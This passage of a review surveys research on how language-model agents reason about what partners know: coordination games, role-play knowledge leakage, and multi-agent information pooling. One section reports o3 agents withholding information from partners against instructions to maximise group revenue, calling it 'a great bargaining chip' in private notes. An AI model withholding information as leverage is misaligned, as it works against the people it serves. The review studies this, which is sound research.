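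The level 3 speaker's slightly shorter messages led to more mistakes. A literal listener chose correctly in 85.5% of games with the level 1 speaker and in 80.5% with the level 3 speaker. Giving the listener level 2 reasoning raised its accuracy with the level 3 speaker only to 81.2%, even though that speaker had designed its messages for such a listener. Naszádi and colleagues explain that the listener had not learned the words perfectly, so it still benefited from hearing both colour and shape. Listeners also learned better from the more explicit speaker, whether or not they could reason about its choices. Being explicit is safer when the speaker doesn't know how the listener reasons, and it can help even when the speaker does know.

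Kang and colleagues tested what happens when agents have slightly wrong models of each other. They began with agents that could barely distinguish between pairs of objects of similar colour. Giving the speaker an exact copy of the listener raised accuracy on these pairs only from 53.0% to 55.6%, because the listener responded much the same way to all the messages the speaker considered.

Accuracy rose much further when both agents reasoned about each other. In one method, which reached 80.6%, the speaker chose the best message for each object given how the listener would interpret it, then the listener revised its interpretation given those choices, and they repeated this until neither changed. A second method reached 94.0% by having both agents work out which combinations of messages and interpretations would always succeed, then choose among them by a shared rule. The speaker could now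 send "okdcc" for some white objects, and the listener understood how it differed from "okccc".

These results required exact copies. When the agents instead learned models of each other from experience, the models were about 97% similar to the real partner, but accuracy fell to 68.6% with the first method and 69.9% with the second, which lost more than half of its gain. Accuracy probably fell because both methods relied on small differences between messages that the agents had previously treated as nearly the same. A model can get these differences wrong even if it predicts the partner well on average.

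### Shorter messages over repeated exchanges

Partners who talk repeatedly can build up shared information instead of guessing at it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inviting a first-time visitor to meet "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building". For the second visit, "on the patio" is enough, as the short phrase has become a convention between the two people.

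Large models that handle text and images do not usually shorten their descriptions like this without special training. Vaduguru and colleagues trained one to do so in simulated games, where a speaker model repeatedly described the same four images to a listener model. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and training favoured the shortest successful one over longer or unsuccessful ones. Success and effort also determine the speaker's utility in RSA. The researchers did not use human conversations as examples or reward the speaker for repeating earlier words.

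The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. Over a game with tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker mostly reused words from its earlier descriptions and dropped details it no longer needed, such as "with triangle tail" for one tangram. By the last round, people responded faster to it than to models that had not learned to shorten their messages.

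The speaker needed both parts of its training. When trained only for success, it was accurate, but its messages became 7% longer over a game. When trained only for brevity, it wrote short messages, but a simulated listener performed close to chance with them because the training did not reward keeping the word that identifies the image.

In these games, the listener saw the same images and the same record of earlier turns as the speaker. The only private information was which image was the target. The speaker therefore learned to use shared history without having to work out whether the listener had it. A newcomer who joined in the last round would lack that history, like a first-time visitor told to come to "the patio". Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model that aims only for efficiency might leave out information the listener needs, for example when recommending a product.

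### Codes that outsiders cannot read

A convention made of English words gives a newcomer some clues to its meaning, but an emergent code such as "hc" gives none, and Li and Bowling note that people often find these codes hard to interpret. They tested whether some codes are easier for a new listener to learn. One artificial code always used the same symbol for a given colour or shape, while others assigned the same messages to objects at random. New listeners learned the regular code much faster.

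Li and Bowling then tried to make regular codes emerge by replacing the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps. They measured regularity by how closely similarities between objects matched similarities between the messages describing them, where 1 is a perfectly regular code. On average, the score rose to 0.59 after 50 listeners. With a single permanent listener, it fell to 0.51, and the code became harder to teach as training continued. A permanent listener puts no pressure on the speaker to avoid exceptions the pair has already memorised.

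Training with ten listeners and replacing them one at a time had less effect, leaving the measure at about 0.56. Replacing all ten at once raised it to 0.59 again. Li and Bowling suggest that an abrupt change makes the speaker try more varied messages. The speaker learns a code that newcomers can pick up more quickly, but it sees only the target, so it sends beginners and experts the same message.

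## Language models that credit others with their own knowledge

Large language models learned a common language from human text, so they do not have to invent a code to talk to a partner. They also learned a good deal about how people's knowledge differs. Researchers first tested this with questions about false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists used with children in the 1980s, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. A child passes the test by answering that Sally will look in the basket.

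Language models do well on written versions of such tasks, but Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, give reasons for caution. Training text contains many similar stories, so a model may get the answer from familiar wording. A correct answer also does not show that the model would use it when making a decision. In simulated conversations, one model often speaks for each character in turn while reading a record of the whole scene, so a character that seems to understand the others may only be repeating what the model has read.

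### A word game with unequal knowledge

Rocca and colleagues therefore replaced the questions with a game, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. In EAST, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word. For example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows whose profession:

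| Who knows the partner's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can rely only on his own profession, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither player | bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

When only the tailor knows her partner's profession, she has to rule out "fabric" and "stitches", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. The surgeon knows that his partner knows his profession, so he can expect her to accommodate him. His prompt has a small gap, because it omits that the tailor knows he is unaware of her profession. If she did not know this, she would have less reason to choose "scalpel".

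The expected word is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A player who ignores professions might choose "stitches" because it relates to both "fabric" and "scalpel". But the players are copies of one model, so almost any rule that ignores professions should help them match. A tailor who picks "fabric" is relying on something only she knows.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of professions and words. They prompted each model in three ways: to give only the word, to reason step by step, or to reason about what the other player knows. With three conditions, this made 1,260 games, but only ten for each combination of model, prompt and condition.

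Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the test, matched on the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other, smaller models did so in fewer than half of the games when both players knew and in about 20–30% when only one did. Random choices would produce such a match in about 6% of games.

When neither player knew, most models succeeded 10–30% of the time with the prompt about the other player's knowledge and almost always failed with the other prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt. At least one player usually chose the word for its own profession, a simple form of the egocentric assumption.

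The written reasoning in failed games shows how players went wrong. When only one player knew the other's profession, players most often made false claims about what their partner knew or didn't consider it at all. One tailor wrote "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor", although it had been told the opposite. When neither knew, players most often treated their own word as obvious to everyone, and many of them also misstated what their partner knew. One tailor assumed that the other player was a tailor too.

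In many other failed games, the players correctly described in their reasoning what each of them knew, but still chose different words. Better answers to questions about beliefs would not have prevented these failures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and classified the errors, so its high score may partly reflect agreement with its own word associations. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people or formally checked the classifications against human judgements. However, word associations cannot explain why a player contradicted its prompt.

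### Cat and Dog between independently built models

The players in EAST were copies of one model. Hayler and colleagues also paired different models in Cat and Dog, where the lamp has no agreed meaning and removing the wall guarantees 5 points. In the prompts, the researchers told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. The pairs still averaged well below 5 points.

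In the episode where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 found opposite conventions natural, Gemini considered the safe 5 points and concluded that it could not be sure of getting 10. It used the lamp anyway because it expected another AI to aim for 10 as well. A partner aiming for 10 could still misread the lamp, and Gemini's published reasoning contains no estimate of how likely that was. GPT-5.2 did not consider ending the game for half a point.

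Some models failed in a more basic way. Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on both when they saw a cat and when they saw a dog. This signal contains no information, even for a partner with the same idea of what is natural. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. When they had to guess and saw only the lamp, they ended the game.

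Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. An egocentric assumption is reasonable here, because a copy should find the same convention natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, but it followed none, because it turned the lamp on for both animals.

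These failures may not all come from poor reasoning about the partner. A model might mistakenly believe that "on means cat" is an established rule, like stopping at a red light, in which case it would be right to expect its partner to know it. Hayler and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate this explanation from weak reasoning about partners. They also found that models were strongly averse to giving up 5 points to remove the wall, which may have made an arbitrary convention more attractive.

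More reasoning helped some models and harmed others. The table below shows how often three recent models removed the wall at different reasoning effort settings.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort but only 0.86 at high effort. Longer reasoning made it more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that its partner would follow it.

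Newer models were not consistently better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2, but Gemini improved. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on "on means cat", while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 games where it moved first, which suggests that it removed the wall every time.

### A shared definition of good coordination

Developers could agree on general advice for their models before the models interact. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. Their handwritten version tells a model to avoid any plan that uses a signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, or that gives the players roles that could be swapped. This rules out "on means cat" because "on means dog" would work equally well.

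With this text in their prompts, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in all 80 games of Cat and Dog, though there were only five games for each of the 16 combinations of models and roles. Worked examples of good coordination from three other games were less reliable, and some combinations still averaged below zero.

However, the definition can discourage models from using conventions that would work. In a ten-round version of the game, players can learn what a signal means from the results of earlier rounds. Without the definition, pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8. With it, pairs of both models took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50.

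In another small game, the assumption that a partner shares one's own idea of what is natural was correct. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs that play both roles, then paired programs written by different models. A safe choice earned 8 points, and a shared convention could earn 10. The programs averaged 9.53 because most independently matched the letter A with the number 1 and C with 2. The definition reduced the average to 7.10.

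The same preference for order failed in Cat and Dog. Some programs matched "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles and −0.51 when programs written by different models played together. The definition raised the second average to 4.46. A model therefore needs to judge which of its habits other models are likely to share, and it cannot learn this from a general warning against arbitrary conventions.

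Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for a better definition. It found a shorter one, which recommends actions that would make sense if the partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this definition than with the handwritten one when it played against copies of itself. Programs written by different models improved modestly.

### Characters that know too much

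In EAST and Cat and Dog, a model has its own information and must work out what its partner knows. By contrast, a model that plays a character in a game often reads a full record of the scene but must speak for someone who has seen or heard only part of it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models can leave out what the character doesn't know. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

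In one scene, a character who does not speak Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks him what they said. The record lists the languages he speaks, so the model should write him as unable to answer. Many models have him mention the mirror or the warehouse anyway.

A character might also name the right place by guessing. To measure this, Zhang gave each of 480 scenes a counterfactual twin, identical except for the hidden object and place. The measure of leakage is

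$$D=P(\text{reply uses its own scene's fact})-P(\text{reply uses the twin's fact}).$$

A guess made without using the hidden fact is equally likely to match a scene or its twin, so these guesses cancel out on average. $D$ would be 100 percentage points if every reply named the fact from its own scene and none named the fact from the twin scene.

Across 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), $D$ was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. The leak also affected characters' actions. When four of the models chose where a character should search, changing the hidden fact shifted the choice by 49–63 points.

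When asked separately, ten of the 11 models recognised in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the foreign speech. The leak was still 68 points in the scenes where models answered correctly. One character said it could not understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot. Misunderstanding the character's limits contributed more to the leak for unheard speech, because two models often answered wrongly about what the character could hear.

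Earlier tests that Zhang cites found a similar gap: models correctly reported what a story character believed but mispredicted what the character would do. People can show this gap too. A correct answer about what a character knows therefore doesn't establish that the model believes it, because the model must also use that answer when it writes the character's words.

Most proprietary models did much better when the companion asked what had been said. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked by at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 by at most 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at most 9. They used permitted information in about 99% of replies, so they did not avoid leaks by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked by 26 points when the record only listed the character's languages, but by 3 with more reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked by more than 70 points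 for both foreign and unheard speech, so size alone does not prevent leaks.

Some models had a low leak only with certain prompt formats. Gemma-4-31B did not leak unheard speech in one set of scenes, but when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, its leak rose to 62 points. On a new set, the same change raised it from 0 to 96. For Qwen3.8-27B, a different character description raised the leak from 9 points to 68. Changing four features of the prompt together raised it from 0 to 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A low leak in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model will have a low leak in another.

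Zhang suggests that models leak because they learned from fiction, where the writer knows everything and often tells the reader what a character has missed. Models leaked 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech when asked to write the line as the scene's author, compared with 82 and 87 when they spoke as the character. These results fit the explanation, but Zhang did not examine the models' internal activations. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand reduced the leak by about 20 points.

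### Why filtering the input works

With filtering, the model does not have to withhold anything. Zhang used the scene record to build a separate view for each character, replacing events the character could not follow with what the character could still observe. For example, a character who cannot see what Alex is hiding gets "Alex appears to put something away." Across the 11 open-weight models, filtering reduced the average leak over four kinds of hidden information from 61 points to zero, while use of permitted information stayed almost the same.

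Removing hidden events completely also stopped the leak, but characters then lost information they should have had. For example, a character who does not understand Japanese should still notice that someone is speaking. In four models, characters mentioned the observable part of an event in 32% of replies, compared with 100% when their view described it.

Asking the model to do the filtering was less reliable. In one method, the model first listed what the character could perceive and understand, then answered from the list. This cut the leak by about 65% on average, but it depended on the list being correct. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. In another method, the model wrote a filtered version of the scene. Qwen3.8-27B left out what was said in Japanese even when the character understood Japanese, so the character could no longer report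 it.

The scene record works better because it already lists who has access to what, and ordinary software can apply those rules before the model reads anything. The method therefore depends on an accurate record. A designer who does not know which agent has read which file cannot build the right view for each agent.

Filtering prevents a model from using information that its character lacks, but it does not help the model work out what someone else knows. The players in EAST and Cat and Dog had no access to their partner's private information, and they still made false assumptions about it. A subagent with a fresh conversation cannot use files it has never seen, but the main agent still has to decide what to tell it. Filtering also cannot combine facts that different agents hold, as hidden-profile tasks require.

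### Mismatched depth of reasoning

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they have the same information, because each misjudges how the other reasons. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. In their simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points when the choices differ and nothing when they match.

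Suppose both players have just chosen A. A level 0 player expects its partner to repeat A, so it switches to B. A level 1 player assumes that its partner is at level 0 and will switch, so it stays with A. When these two play each other, their choices differ from then on. Two level 0 players both switch and match again. Two level 1 players both stay with A in every round because each expects the other to switch. A level 2 player expects a level 1 partner to stay, so it switches.

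In the version where players saw only their partner's last choice, pairs one level apart scored the full 75 points and all other pairs scored zero. The difference was smaller in Overcooked, a cooking game, where pairs one level apart took an average of 44–51 steps to deliver a soup and other pairs took 84–100. Failed attempts counted as 100 steps.

Two level 1 players fail to coordinate because each assumes that the other reasons less deeply than it does, when both reason the same way. This is almost the opposite of an egocentric player's mistake. More reasoning about a partner can therefore make coordination worse. A level 1 player that moves up to level 2 will coordinate well with a level 1 player, but no longer with a level 0 player.

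Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts what a partner at level 0, 1 or 2 would do, compares each prediction with the partner's actual choice, and gives more weight to the levels with fewer wrong predictions. In one version, the agent always uses the level with the fewest wrong predictions. It scored at least 70 points with partners at fixed levels, but two such agents paired together scored zero. In another version, the agent picks a level at random, and each wrong prediction makes it less likely to pick that level again. Two of these agents averaged 68 points, because the random choices let them stop making the same adjustment at the same time.

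Depth mattered less in a game with three options, where any two different choices earned points. Pairs of level 1 players averaged 54 points instead of zero. Mu and colleagues also made the model's choices more random in this experiment, so either change could explain the improvement.

A mismatch in reasoning depth cannot explain why a tailor in EAST claims that an uninformed surgeon knows her profession, or why a character repeats speech it could not hear. Deeper reasoning also cannot reveal what the lamp means in Cat and Dog, because both meanings remain equally good at every level. A mismatch in depth is a better explanation when players must take different roles. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, two players must cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long. When copies of Grok 4.1 Fast used the handwritten definition of good coordination, the share of failed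 games rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge.

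## Teams of language models that fail to pool what they know

Psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks since the 1980s to study how groups pool information. In these tasks, the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that its members hold separately. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the design for language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

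### The evacuation task

In one HiddenBench task, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. They have the following facts:

| Who has it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies |
| Everyone | A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school is usable but lacks privacy |
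| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But the first two private facts together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the other two mean the tunnel is blocked, so only the driveway to North Hill remains. None of the private facts looks decisive alone, and the report that the river is still below the bridge may even sound reassuring.

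The agents vote, discuss the choice and vote again. Li and colleagues do not tell them that their information differs. Each agent's private fact is mixed randomly among the shared ones, so the agent cannot tell which fact the others lack. It can easily make the egocentric assumption that every agent has read the same list. The researchers also instruct the agents in the prompt to write messages of only one or two sentences, which leaves little room to repeat the whole list.

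Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best team score, 67.1%, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in teams than with all the facts, and GPT-5 Nano did no better after discussion than before.

The size of the average gap depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. They also wrote three tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of people. This selection ensures low accuracy before discussion and high accuracy with all the facts, but it does not determine how much discussion helps.

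People struggle with these tasks too. Li and colleagues gave three of them to groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to discuss each choice in an online chat. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people but only 31% for GPT-4.1, although the model reasoned better than people when it had all the facts.

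### Why the private facts stay private

Li and colleagues then changed one feature of the discussion at a time, using GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks:

| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Tell agents that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Tell agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Tell one of the four agents to dissent | 49.2% |
| Add an agent that summarises each round | 10.0% |
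| Have every agent disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

Agents could use the private facts once they were shared. The teams that disclosed everything did better than single agents that had all the facts from the start. The summaries did not help because they could include only what an agent had already mentioned.

Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy by only 13 points, so being unaware of the difference explains only part of the failure. An agent told that its list is different still has to guess which item the others' lists are missing. Instructing agents to share everything removes that problem, yet accuracy was still 50 points lower than when disclosure was forced. The request for short messages may have contributed. Agents may also be less likely to mention a fact that seems unimportant on its own once the group starts to agree.

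Agents in the better teams noticed when they learned something new. One remarked, "Your point about the dam is new to me", which showed the others that their lists differed. In weaker teams, agents endorsed East Town before anyone mentioned the private facts. Longer discussions did not reliably correct this. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though the drop between 15 and 20 rounds may be due to chance because there were only three tasks.

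Larger teams seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points with three agents and by 0.6 points with seven. However, the gain did not shrink steadily as teams grew, and Li and colleagues used different tasks for each team size, with only five to seven tasks for every size except teams of four. Differences between the tasks may therefore explain some of the decline.

The ICML summary of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes a simple remedy in which each agent has to bring up new facts and challenge the answer the group currently favours. This substantially narrowed the gap in several model families. The remedy resembles a combination of the two prompts that worked best in the earlier test, the one to share and the one to dissent.

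### Two coding agents against one

The agents in HiddenBench start with fixed lists of facts, but coding agents keep creating new private information as they make edits that their partners cannot see. *CooperBench* tests how well coding agents keep track of each other's work in 652 tasks. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. They can exchange messages at any time, but each sees only its own assignment and its own copy of the code. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. For comparison, they also have a single agent add both features.

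Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but pairs that could communicate did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, though. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two sets of changes conflicted in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents often told each other where they would edit without explaining what the new code would do. In one failed run, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed which parameter values to use.

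The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other continued as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in the remaining 26%, agents failed to exchange necessary information, for example by leaving a question unanswered. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement, because several things can go wrong in the same run.

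In one run, the first agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner explained where it would insert some related code. The first agent then edited the file as if the partner's code would not be there. It had received the information but relied on its own copy of the program, which did not contain the partner's changes. This failure differs from the one in HiddenBench, where agents often never mention the decisive fact.

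The researchers suggest that training may encourage this. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. This distrust makes cooperation harder when an agent can't see its partner's code. The researchers did not test this explanation. In the successful runs, agents often made their commitments more specific, for example by agreeing on exact line ranges and confirming who would edit each one.

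### When strong models share everything

Some teams of language models pool their information almost perfectly. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gives two agents different views of a row of coloured shapes. Alice sees only each shape's position, Bob sees only each shape's colour, and each has to fill in the missing details. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle, even those with 20 pieces, usually in only two turns because each agent immediately sent all its information.

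Older models did worse. Without feedback, GPT-4o solved 43.3% of five-piece puzzles and Claude 3.5 solved 66.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 11B solved none. Many models sent one piece of information at a time, and the weakest often ignored their partner's messages.

Information about the partner did not always help. Claude 3.5 solved 83.3% of puzzles when each agent learned whether its own answer and its partner's were correct. The rate fell to 36.7% when the agents also learned which positions were wrong in both answers. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the extra detail confused the agents because Alice could not see Bob's wrong answer.

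The blanks Alice sees where the colours should be are a more plausible explanation for the success of GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 than the small size of the task. A 20-piece puzzle requires the agents to exchange many more facts than the four private ones in the evacuation task. But Alice knows what she lacks, and all the facts she has are relevant. An agent in HiddenBench sees no blanks, and the shared facts already suggest an answer, so it has to suspect that something is missing before it has a reason to ask.

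Knowing that agents have different information therefore helps an agent most when it also knows what information it lacks. The comparison between AsymPuzl and HiddenBench is not conclusive, because they differ in several ways and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in HiddenBench. In AsymPuzl, the program also repeated each agent's original clues at every turn, so the agents could not lose track of them.

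### Agents that could share but do not

The agents described so far seem to fail because they don't realise what their partners need, but an agent might know this and still withhold the information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this explanation with ten copies of a model that hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent works on two tasks at a time and needs four pieces for each task. A public directory shows who holds every piece, so not knowing who holds what cannot explain a failure to share.

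An agent loses nothing by sending a copy of a piece, and the instructions tell agents to maximise the group's total revenue. But each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes itself, so it does not benefit from helping others. Agents that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, the program sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the program answered all the requests and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, rounded to whole numbers.

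| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The results for o3 fit the withholding explanation well. It did almost everything right when the program answered requests, but it completed few tasks when the agents had to answer them. In 39.3% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks.

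The evidence for o3-mini is weaker. It answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated, so it does not seem unwilling to respond. In each round, the automated version requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, so the agents may have received more requests than they could handle.

Withholding probably does not explain most of the failures in HiddenBench. In the evacuation task, an agent gains nothing if the others make the wrong choice, and it cannot bargain with a private fact if it doesn't know which fact is private. GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to the model in the HiddenBench experiments on disclosure, wrote about withholding in only 0.3% of its notes. It also did poorly when the program answered every request, so its main problem was carrying out the task. But a model like o3 might still not share its information even if it better understood what its partners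 know.

### Asking, sharing and checking

An agent usually knows more about what it lacks than about what its partner lacks, so asking for information should be easier than deciding what to share. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, compare asking and sharing in a sorting game. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and put objects in four bins. Each can reach only two bins and has only some of the rules, such as "these two objects belong in the same bin". Neither knows which rules the other has.

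The researchers trained agents with different permitted messages and then added a verifier, a program that checks four moves the agent proposes and picks the first valid one. It rejects moves that are physically impossible, messages that repeat known information, and placements that contradict the rules the agent knows or what those rules imply. The table shows the percentage of games that agents based on Llama 3.1 8B completed.

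| Permitted messages | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and share | 58.7 | 89.3 |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Share without asking | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| None | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| None, and no written reasoning | 84.7 | 94.3 |

Agents that could ask for information did much better than those that could only volunteer it. Without a verifier, 79% of the rules that agents volunteered were redundant when neither agent could ask, compared with 60% when agents could both ask and share. The verifier also helped in every condition, but partly by working out the consequences of the rules for the agents, so the gain does not show that they became better at judging what their partners knew.

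The last row shows that agents can succeed without pooling information. These agents exchanged no messages and found the right bins largely by trial and error. When they played with people, they completed 91.1% of games, compared with 92.2% for agents that could ask and share. But the game rejected nearly twice as many of their placements, and people found them more confusing. Trial and error works here because a wrong placement wastes only a turn, but it would not help the village leaders, who cannot try the bridge first.

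### Briefing an agent that cannot see the plan

A main agent that briefs a subagent in a fresh conversation has to supply whatever the subagent cannot find for itself. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies a similar situation with a simulated Lego model. Three directors each see one side of the finished model, and a builder has to construct it from their instructions. Everyone can see the unfinished model, but only the builder can move blocks.

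The builder could use an exploration tool that interprets each director's instruction and estimates how much the resulting move would advance the structure. The table shows how much of the structure GPT-4.1 mini agents added in 20 turns, excluding any part already complete at the start.

| Condition | Progress in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One builder that sees every side and receives a list of legal moves | 62.4 |
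| Directors and a builder that all see every side | 10.1 |
| Private views, with the exploration tool | 5.8 |
| Private views, without the tool | 1.4 |

Most of the loss occurred before the researchers made any information private. Turning the views into instructions and choosing among them was difficult even when everyone saw the same thing. But the single builder's list of legal moves was based on the finished model, so the first two rows do not isolate the loss caused by communication.

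The exploration tool helped, but progress remained slow. VanderHoeven and colleagues also told the builder to consider whether each instruction was accurate, relevant, clear and sufficiently informative. This prompt raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points with the tool, but gave no improvement without it.

Longer instructions would not necessarily make up for missing details. Moves succeeded more often when directors correctly gave a block's colour, size and layer, but longer instructions from Qwen3.5 9B led to more failed moves by the GPT-4.1 mini builder. Directors also kept giving instructions after their own side was complete, and following these often led to a failed move. Good instructions therefore need to include the details the builder lacks and omit those it cannot use.

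People playing the original game could clarify a poor instruction by asking about it. When one director said only "The long", the builder asked about the colours, and another director told him that the bottom block was green. A subagent that can send only a final report cannot ask such questions while it works.

### A limit on what delegation can achieve

Even a perfectly organised team cannot do better than an ideal decision-maker that has all its information. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove this for teams in which messages pass from one stage to the next without loops. Let $E$ be all the information that enters the team, whether shared or private, and let $Y$ be the correct answer. If action $a$ has loss $\ell(a,Y)$, the lowest expected loss that any decision rule $\delta$ can achieve with information $H$ is

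$$V(H)=\inf_\delta\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(H),Y)\big].$$

The team's final action $A$ can depend only on $E$ and on random choices that carry no further information about $Y$. For any given $E$, its expected loss is an average over the actions the team might take, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A,Y)\big]\ge V(E).$$

If the last agent sees only a message $M$ made from $E$, the same argument gives $V(M)\ge V(E)$. A summary can preserve all the relevant evidence in $E$, but it cannot add any.

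Ao and colleagues also calculate the cost of what a message leaves out. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the cost is

$$V(M)-V(E)=I(Y;E\mid M),$$

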